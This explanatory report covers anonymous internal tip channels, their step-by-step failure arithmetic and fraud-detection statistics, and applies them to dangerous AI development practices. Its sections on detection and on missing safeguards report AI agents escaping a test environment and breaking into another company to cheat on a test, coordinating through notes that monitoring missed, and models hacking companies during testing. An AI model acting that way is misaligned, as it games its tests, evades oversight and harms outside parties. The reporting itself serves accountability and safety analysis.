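# Anonymous internal tip channels and dangerous AI development practices

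## How an anonymous tip channel works

An internal tip channel is a route inside an organisation for reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger. It can be a phone line, a web form, an email address or a designated officer, and an outside firm often runs it. According to Terracol (2022), in *Internal whistleblowing systems*, an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, such a system should receive reports safely, protect the people who make them and guide the organisation's response. Many channels accept anonymous reports, where the recipient does not know who sent them. Some AI developers now offer such channels to staff with safety concerns.

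In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer is sorting old evaluation records when she finds that a required test never ran. The company has a safety framework, which is its published rules on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards each risk level requires. Under those rules, staff must measure how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks before anyone in the company uses it. Her colleagues have been using the newest model for three weeks. Someone ticked the box for the cyberattack test on the release checklist, but the results folder, which she and five other people can open, is empty.

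Outside researchers suspect that things like this happen. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, said in a September briefing that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan was speaking as an outsider about developers in general, so his remark is a reason to take the case seriously but doesn't prove that any company has done the same.

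### Six steps from knowledge to action

A tip channel can only help if someone knows about the danger. The engineer does, more or less by luck, but nobody notices some dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a test OpenAI had set them. The agents had been exchanging notes for months before the break-in, and OpenAI's own technical report showed that its monitoring had missed their activity, Gioino writes. Staff who relied on that monitoring had nothing to report.

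The engineer who knows about the problem then has to decide whether to report it. She wonders whether her manager will guess it was her, whether anyone will act, and whether her team will think her disloyal. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* (Maslen, 2023) reviews the research on these deterrents. It cites a study by the British whistleblowing charity Protect, which found that employees may raise an issue with their employer twice but rarely a third time if nobody acts.

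If she fills in the web form, someone has to read her report, see that it concerns safety, and pass it to a person who can investigate and had no part in the decision. This is easy to get wrong. A form designed for harassment and expense claims may have no category for a missing cyber evaluation, and the report may even go to the manager who ticked the box. Maslen recommends investigators who are free of conflicts of interest and have direct access to the board. Speed matters too. The European Union's whistleblower directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to follow it up, which is a long time if the model is already in daily use. According to Maslen, food and pharmaceutical companies acknowledge reports and take concrete measures within 24 hours.

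Next, investigators question the reporter and check the records. How far they get depends on the report's investigability, the extent to which it gives them enough information to check whether it is true. "Management ignores safety" gives them almost nothing to check. The model's name, the missing test, the folder and the date give them a place to start, though they will still need to ask whether the test could have run on another system and who filled in the checklist. If the engineer withheld her name, they can ask her only through a two-way anonymous inbox, a message system that lets them question her while her identity stays hidden. They can also pull the test logs and interview whoever signed the checklist.

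The investigators then decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. Someone with authority has to act on their finding, in this case by taking the model out of use until the test has run. A compliance officer may be able to recommend disciplining an employee but have no power over a model. The chief executive or the board can stop its use, but they may also be the people who most want to keep it running.

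### Why one weak step is enough

A channel surfaces a danger, and gets something done about it, only if every step succeeds. For a danger that really exists, the chance of that is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(acted on) = P(known) × P(reported | known) × P(taken in | reported) × P(investigated | taken in) × P(confirmed | investigated) × P(acted on | confirmed)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

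To use invented numbers, if each of the six steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the product is about 53 per cent (0.9⁶), so a channel with no obvious flaw still loses almost half the dangers. If one step falls to 10 per cent, say because staff are afraid to report, and the other five stay at 90, the result drops to about 6 per cent. Perfecting those five steps would raise it only to 10 per cent, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Raising the weak step from 10 to 20 per cent would do more, doubling the result to about 12 per cent.

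The same arithmetic applies to anonymity, which may bring in more reports but leave investigators with less to go on. As a made-up example, suppose 30 per cent of witnesses would report under their own names, and investigators could properly check 80 per cent of those reports. Investigators could then check reports from 24 per cent of all witnesses. If 60 per cent of witnesses would report anonymously, investigators would have to be able to check more than 40 per cent of those reports for anonymity to do better. Checking half of them would raise the overall figure to 30 per cent, while checking only 30 per cent would lower it to 18 per cent. Whether real channels are above or below break-even is an empirical question.

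This is hard to settle because hotline statistics include only the reports a company receives. They omit dangers that nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed but kept quiet about. The formula also leaves out other ways a danger may come to light, such as audits, and the harm a false accusation does to the person accused.

### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but keeps the name from others. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* describes confidentiality as a condition set by the reporter, under which the recipient shares the name only with the reporter's consent. A named report is any report whose sender gives a name, so every confidential report is also a named one.

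Some channels fall between anonymous and named reporting. CIRAS, an independent British service for health and safety concerns, takes reporters' details, questions them at length, and then passes the concern to the company without anything that might identify them. According to CIRAS, someone who reports anonymously never learns what happened as a result and cannot question the company's response. A two-way anonymous inbox can allow some of that contact if the reporter logs back in.

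An unsigned report can still reveal who wrote it. Maslen points out that if only certain employees have access to the information at the core of a report, one of them must be its source, and encryption cannot change that. These employees are the pool of possible reporters, from which someone may guess the author. In the invented case the pool is six people, but it is smaller in practice if the engineer is the only one who ever asks awkward questions about testing.

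A bigger pool hides the reporter better and makes a report more likely. If all six noticed the empty folder and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 74 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because colleagues do not decide independently and each may leave it to the others.

### What "substantiated" means

Investigators substantiate a report when they find its allegation wholly or partly correct. The substantiation rate is the share of closed reports that they substantiate. The usual benchmark comes from the hotline and compliance-software company NAVEX, whose customers had a median rate of 44 per cent in 2025. However, NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) includes only substantiated and unsubstantiated reports in the denominator, leaving out cases that a company closed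 for "insufficient information".

NAVEX defines unsubstantiated reports as ones that investigation proves inaccurate, which is stricter than the word suggests. Other bodies use the word differently. Under the US federal rules on prisons (eCFR), an allegation is "unfounded" if investigators determined that the event did not occur, and "unsubstantiated" if they had too little evidence to decide. An unsubstantiated report in this second sense may be true. For example, if an engineer correctly reports that a test was never run, but someone deletes the test logs before investigators ask for them, the investigators may be unable to confirm the report.

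Suppose a company receives 100 reports, of which 50 are true. Investigators confirm 30 of the true reports and none of the false ones. Of the 70 unconfirmed reports, 20 (29 per cent) are true. The substantiation rate is 30 per cent, although half the reports were true. If the company files 40 of the 70 under "insufficient information", the rate by NAVEX's method rises to 50 per cent, with no change in what anyone reported or discovered. A substantiation rate thus depends on how accurate the reports are, how easy they are to investigate and how staff classify the cases they close, and the single number does not separate these factors.

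### The origin of mandated channels

In the United States, the legal duty to run such a channel comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 30 July 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron and other corporate failures. Enron, an energy company, had restated its earnings for 1997 to 2001 shortly before it went bankrupt in December 2001. A provision of the Act, now in § 78j–1 of the U.S. Code, requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the company's auditors, and its members must be independent of management. Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply.

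When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, wrote the detailed rule in 2003, it explained that an audit committee depends on managers for much of what it knows, that managers may lack the incentive to report their own questionable practices, and that employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. The Act also addresses that fear by banning retaliation, meaning adverse treatment of someone because they raised a concern, according to OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency that handles retaliation complaints.

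The mandate covers what happens after a report arrives in much less detail. Audit committees must have procedures for the "treatment" of complaints, and the Act gives them the authority and funding to hire their own advisers, which helps with an investigation. But the SEC declined to prescribe specific procedures. Some commenters, chiefly consultants and firms that sell such services, had asked it to. Most of the others preferred flexibility, and the SEC agreed that a small company and a multinational need different systems. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) warned lawyers that neither the Act nor the rules addressed what a committee must do with a complaint. Of the six steps, Congress addressed intake and the decision to report, and left most of the rest to the companies.

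The channel is also limited to concerns about accounting or auditing. The SEC refused to restrict it to finance staff, so an engineer at a listed AI developer could use it to report such a concern, but a report about a skipped cyber test would ordinarily fall outside its scope.

### Dangerous AI development practices

The phrase covers five kinds of conduct, one of which is skipping or weakening tests, as in the engineer's case. A test can also be too rushed to mean much. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a 2024 Washington Post account in which members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to fit tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date that the leadership had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's anonymous sources said. Such information can go to the press when an internal channel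 is missing or staff do not trust it.

A safeguard is missing when a developer's own rules or ordinary prudence require it and nobody has put it in place. OpenAI said it deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Gioino, Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models lacked the monitoring it applies to public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Testers can have good reason to switch off a protection, since they want to see what a model can do without it, but doing so is dangerous when nothing else contains the model.

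An insider's report that a safeguard was absent could be accurate and still lead to no finding of a breach, if the rule is loose enough to leave room for dispute over whether the safeguard was required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes a dispute of this kind from February. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards against deceptive or rogue behaviour that its framework required at that level of cyber risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly run on their own for days, and in July the Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now, as Nolan (2026) reported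 in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

A hidden incident is an event, such as an escape from a test environment, that people at the developer know about and conceal from the board, regulators or the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the break-ins described above. If the companies had concealed them, they would have been hidden incidents, and the staff who cleaned up afterwards would have been the most likely source of a tip.

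In the invented case, the company would be making a misleading safety statement if it published a report saying that its new model had completed every required test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also prohibits misleading statements about whether they have complied. The empty folder could therefore be evidence both that the company failed to follow its framework and that it made a misleading statement about its compliance.

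The remaining kind is the reckless but lawful decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and that staff feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A company can train or release a model over its own researchers' objections without breaking any law or company rule. An investigator could confirm that researchers objected and executives overrode them, but still have no standard for calling the decision wrong.

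## How much fraud is found through tips

Fraud examiners have tracked how hidden wrongdoing comes to light since 1996. The best-known count comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud for companies, governments and the police. That count covers occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for by, for example, stealing stock, padding expenses or taking bribes from a supplier.

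ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In a 2025 online survey, ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who the culprit was. It could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. The median duration was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000.

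Tips first brought 43 per cent of these frauds to light. Internal audit came next with 15 per cent, then management review with 13 per cent. External auditors found only 2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent discovered by accident, although 83 per cent of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition since the first, and the figure was also 43 per cent in 2012 (Journal of Accountancy, 2012), 2020 (ACFE, *2020 Report to the Nations*) and 2024. Their lead is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one year's sample. But ACFE asks the same profession much the same questions each time, so all the editions could share a bias.

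Frauds uncovered by tips had already run for a median of 12 months, the same as those found by internal auditors. Automated transaction monitoring was faster, catching frauds after 7 months, as was surveillance, at 6 months, but each found only a few per cent of cases. An AI developer may well have replaced a model within a year, so a tip that took that long would often come too late to prevent the harm.

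### Who sends the tips, and how

Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Since 43 per cent of the frauds were found through tips, employee tips exposed about 24 per cent of all the frauds in the study. That 24 per cent is the more relevant figure for an internal tip channel, because a customer may spot a false invoice but is unlikely to notice that a developer skipped a safety test.

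The study has little data on anonymity. ACFE lists "anonymous" as a separate source, alongside employees and customers, and attributes 14 per cent of tips to it, or about 6 per cent of all the frauds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because examiners could choose more than one source, so some anonymous tips may also be counted under "employee". ACFE does not compare the losses or durations of frauds exposed by anonymous and named tips. The 43 per cent figure covers tips of every kind, including a customer's signed letter and a remark to a manager, so it is not the success rate of anonymous channels.

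The 14 per cent figure may also understate the share of tips that are anonymous. The study includes only cases in which an examiner finished the investigation and identified a culprit. If investigators more often fail to resolve anonymous tips, a larger share of those tips will be missing from the sample.

Among people who used a formal reporting route, 46 per cent used a web form, 34 per cent email and 23 per cent the telephone. Telephone use has been falling for years, and in 2020 it was level with email at 33 per cent. But many people who report fraud tell someone they know instead, most often their direct supervisor (32 per cent). ACFE does not give the split between formal and informal tips, so an unknown share of the 43 per cent of frauds found through tips did not come through a hotline or web form.

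### A share of detections

The sample contains only detected frauds, so the 43 per cent is the share of those frauds that came to light through tips. It does not measure the chance that a tip will expose a given fraud.

Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds in a decade. Tips expose 10, audits and reviews expose 13, and nobody finds the other 77. Tips account for 10 of the 23 detections, or 43 per cent, but expose only 10 per cent of the frauds. If the company then abolishes its audits and reviews and nothing else changes, tips will account for every detection, but the company will find fewer than half as many frauds.

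The study also doesn't show what share of its tips a company can expect to confirm. ACFE started from confirmed frauds and traced how each was discovered, so it didn't count tips that were false, or true but impossible to prove. Hotline data start from the reports, so they can be used to measure what share of them investigators confirm.

### Lower losses where there is a hotline

ACFE also compared the 73 per cent of organisations that had a hotline when the fraud happened with those that did not. The median loss was $100,000 with a hotline and $150,000 without one. The median duration was 12 months with a hotline and 17 without, although another part of the same report gives 11 months for organisations with a hotline. *The battle against fraud*, an academic paper on reporting mechanisms, cites ACFE's 2014 edition as finding that losses were 40.5 per cent lower at organisations with formal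 reporting mechanisms.

The comparison can't establish that the hotline is the cause, because organisations with hotlines differ from the rest in other ways. But it could well be, because a fraud ends sooner if the hotline brings in a tip sooner, and shorter frauds tend to cost less. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $100,000 for those that lasted between seven months and a year.

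In ACFE's study, 85 per cent of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24 per cent of smaller ones. Size alone probably explains little of the gap in losses between organisations with and without hotlines, since the median loss varied only between $100,000 and $126,000 across the study's four size bands. But larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the 17 other anti-fraud controls studied, and all 18 controls were associated with lower losses.

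Organisations whose financial statements were externally audited had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without an audit, the same figures as for hotlines. Yet external auditors detected only 2 per cent of the frauds. Audits may deter some fraud, but they are unlikely to cut the typical loss by a third. More likely, well-run organisations tend to have audits, hotlines and most of the other controls, so each comparison includes part of the effect of all of them.

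A hotline could also lower the median loss without saving any money. If it brings in reports of small thefts that nobody would otherwise have noticed, those thefts enter the sample and pull the median down, even if the large frauds are no smaller. ACFE asks each examiner for their largest case, which probably limits this effect but does not remove it, since an examiner's largest case may still be small.

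A similar problem affects ACFE's claim that employees at organisations with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE bases this on the fact that 71 per cent of employee whistleblowers had the training and 29 per cent did not. But 67 per cent of all the organisations in the study trained their employees, so trained whistleblowers would outnumber untrained ones by about two to one even if training made no difference. Dividing each share of whistleblowers by the matching share of organisations (71 by 67, and 29 by 33) suggests that employee tips exposed frauds about 20 per cent more often where there was training. That estimate does not account for other differences between the organisations.

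The hotline figures in ACFE's survey are consistent with hotlines working, but careful organisations could also be more likely to have hotlines and lose less money for other reasons. Better evidence, which the survey doesn't provide, would come from following the same organisations before and after they set up a hotline, or from introducing hotlines at randomly chosen sites.

### Who exposed the large corporate frauds

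Most of ACFE's cases are thefts from an organisation, whose leaders usually have good reason to want the thief caught, but when managers deceive investors, the company's leaders have something to hide. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds of this second kind, between 1996 and 2004, at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The sample was drawn from shareholder lawsuits and excludes, among others, cases that judges dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million and frauds started by someone other than management. The frauds remain "alleged" because the companies settled before any verdict.

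For each case, the three economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought the fraud to light. Often it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, because the scandal was already emerging when she disclosed what she knew.

In about a third of the 216 cases, the company's own governance exposed the fraud, and the vast majority of these followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group, but this was only about one in eight of the original 216. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) exposed 14.5 per cent of the 152, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent, and the SEC about 7 per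 cent.

The 17 per cent figure probably understates employees' contribution. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist or short seller they credited. Their sample also excludes frauds that companies stopped before they became public, so it would miss cases that an internal channel helped resolve. The same gap weakens their finding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had no detectable effect. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent, with no comparable change for employees, but the data would not show an increase in tips that companies dealt with quietly.

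The economists attribute the employees' lead mainly to access. Staff come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while a regulator or short seller has to go looking for it. Money matters too. In healthcare, a federal law often entitles people who expose fraud against the government to between 15 and 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in others. The healthcare companies did not have more frivolous lawsuits, which is some evidence that the rewards had not simply encouraged false claims.

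Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The 2009 draft puts the share of employees who concealed their identity at 45 per cent in its introduction and 37 per cent in its detailed analysis. These figures cover only employees who spoke up, not those whom the risks kept quiet.

### The frauds that nobody finds

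Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates them using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's other clients, which included about a fifth of large listed companies, came under suspicion and had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for whatever Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers were searching for similar frauds. Comparing the frauds that came out at these companies with those that came out elsewhere gives an idea of how much goes unnoticed under ordinary scrutiny.

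The method uses conditional probability. In any group of companies,

P(fraud and caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught | fraud)

The left-hand side is observable. The economists assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, so P(fraud) is the same for both groups and cancels out when one equation is divided by the other. They also assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which sets P(caught | fraud) to 1 for that group. What remains is

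P(caught | fraud, normal scrutiny) = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

In a hypothetical example where frauds came to light at 3 per cent of former Andersen clients and 1 per cent of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Depending on the definition of fraud, the estimated chance of detection ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines frauds that auditors had exposed with restatements of accounts, the two categories that auditors were best placed to catch. They also estimate that about 10 per cent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average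 year.

Both assumptions are open to challenge. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, the true detection rate is even lower than a third. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the method would overstate the amount of hidden fraud. The economists checked for this with eight measures of fraud and fraud risk from before the collapse, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. The main weakness is the small sample, since only 21 frauds met the auditor-exposed definition. The term "fraud" is also used loosely here, since the restatements need not involve intent to deceive.

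If the kinds of fraud ACFE studies were as hard to find as false accounts at large US companies were around 2001, a third of cases would be detected, 43 per cent of them through tips. Tips would then expose about 14 per cent of all frauds, and anonymous tips about 2 per cent. Both figures are rough, because those false accounts differ from stolen stock or padded expenses in 2025, but they give a better sense of how much fraud tips expose than the 43 per cent figure, which covers only detected frauds.

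### Fraud by owners and executives

Fraud by an owner or executive is the closest match in the fraud data to an AI company's leadership deciding to release a model without the required tests. Such frauds made up 16 per cent of ACFE's 2026 cases.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Organisation fired them | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
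| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Owners and executives accounted for 20 per cent of cases in the 2020 edition, with a median loss of $600,000. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) put them at 23 per cent, with a median loss of $337,000. Their frauds were by far the costliest in all three editions.

Executives' frauds last longer than ordinary employees' and take more each month, about $20,700 against $6,300. Senior people control more money and can overrule the people and procedures meant to stop them. Examiners named "poor tone at the top" as the main weakness that allowed the fraud in about a fifth of executive cases, making it the third most common answer. For employees and managers, the third most common was a lack of management review.

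ACFE's 2026 edition does not break down detection methods by the culprit's rank, so the evidence on how frauds by owners and executives are detected is indirect. ACFE (2006) found that tips exposed 44 per cent of frauds that cost $1 million or more. According to the compliance blog First Reference, another earlier edition found that tips exposed 39 per cent of financial statement frauds. Such frauds often involve owners or executives. Both figures are close to the overall 43 per cent, so tips seem to account for about the same share of detections when the fraud is large or the accounts are false.

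ACFE's sample is weaker support for tip channels than it seems, because it leaves out the cases that matter most here. A chief executive who can influence or prevent an investigation can keep a fraud out of the sample. The economists' 216 cases are a closer fit because they are limited to frauds that management started, and employees exposed only about one in eight of them. Some employees may have first reported the fraud inside the company without result. Of the cases in which the employee's name was known, 29 per cent involved a wrongful-dismissal suit, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those employees had been fired for reporting internally or had gone public in revenge for being fired.

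Even when fraud is confirmed, senior culprits face lighter consequences. Organisations fired about half of the owners and executives whom ACFE's examiners identified, compared with three-quarters of the employees. Part of this gap must exist because owners are unlikely to dismiss themselves.

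## Which hotline reports are substantiated

Hotline records can show which kinds of report tend to be substantiated, unlike ACFE's survey, which covers only confirmed frauds. NAVEX has the largest collection of these records. Its 2026 benchmark covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. Those organisations received 2.37 million reports in 2025.

Few of the reports concern fraud. Nearly half are about workplace conduct, such as harassment, discrimination and rudeness, and only about 2 per cent are about accounting, the subject for which Congress required hotlines. About 82 per cent come from North America, and the top industries on NAVEX's list are retail, health care and finance. The figures mostly describe how American shops, hospitals and banks handle complaints, so they are at best a rough guide to a company that trains AI models.

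### How NAVEX calculates its figures

NAVEX excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. For most measures, it calculates a figure for each remaining organisation and takes the median, so a retailer with 200,000 employees counts the same as a manufacturer with 800. For finer breakdowns, such as the 24 types of allegation, many organisations have too few reports, so NAVEX pools all the reports and calculates a single percentage, which the largest organisations dominate.

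The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record, after 1.57 in both 2023 and 2024. Dividing all 2.37 million reports by all 77 million employees gives a higher figure, 3.1, because some organisations receive far more reports than the median. A tenth of organisations had at least 13.6 reports per 100 employees, and another tenth had 0.3 or fewer. The median also depends on what organisations count. It was 2.36 among those that log every concern, including emails and conversations with managers, and 1.06 among those that count only phone and web reports.

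NAVEX excludes cases closed for insufficient information from its substantiation rate. It also excludes questions from staff, which make up about 8 per cent of reports. It counts partly correct allegations as substantiated, the same as fully correct ones.

The median substantiation rate was 44 per cent in 2025, down from a record 46 per cent in 2024 but above the 41 per cent of 2022. These changes are small next to the differences between organisations. The middle half substantiated between 28 and 62 per cent of allegations, while a tenth substantiated 8 per cent or fewer and another tenth 83 per cent or more. Staff at one company are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as staff at another, so much of that spread probably comes from what companies accept as a report and how they label closed cases.

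### Named and anonymous reports

Investigators confirm about half of named reports and about a third of anonymous ones. Earlier NAVEX medians, given in an undated article by SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, also show anonymous reports being confirmed less often than named ones.

| | Earlier NAVEX median (SHRM) | NAVEX medians, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named reports | 50% | 47–50% |
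| Anonymous reports | 38% | 33–34% |
| Gap | 12 points | 13–17 points |

Part of the reason is that investigators can easily ask questions of a reporter whose name they know. The true gap may also be wider than it appears in the table, because vague anonymous reports are likely to be classified as "insufficient information" and left out of the calculation.

Still, confirming a third of anonymous reports can uncover many problems, especially since 55 per cent of the reports at the median organisation were anonymous. If a hypothetical company closes 60 anonymous reports and 40 named ones, and investigators confirm a third of the anonymous reports and half of the named ones, each group yields 20 findings. The anonymous reports take more work per finding, but without them the company would know about only half as many problems, unless some of those reporters were willing to give their names.

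The reporting channel makes a bigger difference to substantiation than anonymity does. The median substantiation rate was 33 per cent for telephone reports, 39 per cent for web reports and 60 per cent for other reports, which are mostly made in person. People who used the web form were the most likely to withhold their names (71 per cent at the median organisation, compared with 50 per cent by phone and 3 per cent by other routes). Web reports are substantiated more often than phone reports, but this doesn't support NAVEX's claim that anonymity on the web is "not a concern", because callers and web users may report different things. A fair test would compare anonymous and named reports within the same channel.

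The 60 per cent figure for other routes may partly reflect screening by managers. When an employee tells a manager about a problem, the manager may look into it before logging it, and may never log a complaint that seems groundless. NAVEX's data cannot separate this effect from the advantage of talking to the reporter face to face.

### What the allegation is about

The subject of a report matters most to whether it is substantiated. The table gives pooled substantiation rates for 13 of NAVEX's 24 report types, and each type's share of all reports.

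| Type of allegation | Share of reports, 2025 | Substantiated, 2024 | Substantiated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 90% | 83% |
| Insider trading | 0.03% | 80% | 79% |
| Misuse of company assets | 3.8% | 77% | 74% |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 69% | 74% |
| Confidential information | 0.6% | 78% | 73% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 59% | 69% |
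| Health and safety | 6.6% | 70% | 64% |
| Workplace civility | 7.9% | 46% | 48% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 61% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 45% | 45% |
| Bribery and corruption | 0.5% | 39% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 33% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 18% | 16% |

The 83 per cent substantiation rate for imminent threats is a poor guide to how a company would judge a warning that its new AI model could help someone build a weapon. NAVEX uses the category for incidents where someone would generally call the police or fire brigade, such as an employee who has threatened a colleague. There are often witnesses, and it is soon clear whether the threat was real.

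Retaliation claims have one of the lowest substantiation rates, at 16 per cent, although people reported retaliation more often in 2025 than the year before. To confirm a claim, investigators have to establish why a manager acted. They may find that an employee reported a problem in March and lost her bonus in April, and still be unable to show that one led to the other. The accused is usually a manager with power over the reporter, so a company may also be reluctant to find against him. Many of the claims may also be wrong. The low rate could result from any mixture of these, and NAVEX advises boards to check that investigators are treating such claims rigorously. Staff who expect the company to dismiss a retaliation claim have less reason to risk reporting a problem in the first place.

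Substantiation rates for rare types of report vary widely from year to year. The rate for global trade reports, which cover breaches of sanctions and export rules, was 76 per cent in 2022, 22 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2024. Fewer than one report in a thousand is of this type, so a handful of companies can change the rate.

Pooling distorts the rates for some of the common types too. The pooled rate for accounting reports fell by 15 percentage points in 2025, but the median organisation's rate stayed at 50 per cent, which suggests that the fall came from a few large companies. For allegations about misused assets, the pooled rate was 74 per cent, but the median organisation's was only 50 per cent. The table is therefore best used as a rough ranking.

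### From incident to outcome

At the median organisation, a typical report arrives eight days after the incident, unchanged since 2023. NAVEX argues that shorter delays are better, partly because memories fade. It does not publish substantiation rates by length of delay, but it publishes the substantiation rate and the delay for each broad category of report.

| Category | Median delay before report | Median substantiation rate |
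|---|---|---|
| Environment, health and safety | 5 days | 52% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 15 days | 50% |
| Misuse of assets | 9 days | 50% |
| Business integrity | 8 days | 47% |
| Workplace conduct | 8 days | 39% |
| Other | 7 days | 36% |

Categories of reports that arrive sooner are not confirmed more often. Accounting reports are the slowest to arrive, yet investigators confirm them as often as reports about misused assets. Workplace complaints arrive about a week sooner than accounting reports and are confirmed less often. Delay probably matters more for some subjects than for others, because ledgers last for months while a hallway conversation survives only in the memory of those who were there. Within a single category, prompt reports could still be confirmed more often than late ones.

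The median time to close a case after a report arrives is 28 days, a week longer than in 2024. Medians can't strictly be added together, but a concern that takes eight days to reach the company and 28 to resolve takes about five weeks in total. Even cases involving imminent threats took a median of 16 days to close.

Organisations took no action on 13.7 per cent of substantiated reports in 2025. The share was 22 per cent for environment, health and safety reports, and 36 per cent at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. Some of those cases may have needed no further action by the time the investigation ended.

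### What predicts management's response

The main academic study of these systems, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), also uses NAVEX's records. It covers nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US listed companies. Stubben and Welch could not see the text of the reports, but they knew each report's subject, how the reporter had learned of the problem, how often managers opened the file and how the case ended. Human-resources matters made up 55 per cent of the reports and accounting 0.7 per cent.

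According to Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, the average report was opened six times during its review, which suggests that most companies did not have a hotline merely as a formality. The professors rated each company's use of its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them, and these measures tended to rise together. Welch told Fox in an interview for *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* that he did not believe the volume of reports and management's engagement with them could be separated.

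Older and more profitable companies used their hotlines more actively, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, which summarises an earlier version of the study with just over 900 companies. Companies with entrenched managers used them less. The professors measured entrenchment with an index of arrangements that protect executives and directors from shareholders, such as staggered board elections, which make it hard to replace the whole board at once. Companies whose accounts relied more heavily on managers' discretionary adjustments, a common sign of massaged earnings, also used their hotlines less. The study cannot show whether such companies discourage reports or an active hotline makes it harder to massage earnings.

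Hotlines are least active at the companies where shareholders have the least control over management, which weakens the hope that a hotline will restrain powerful executives.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

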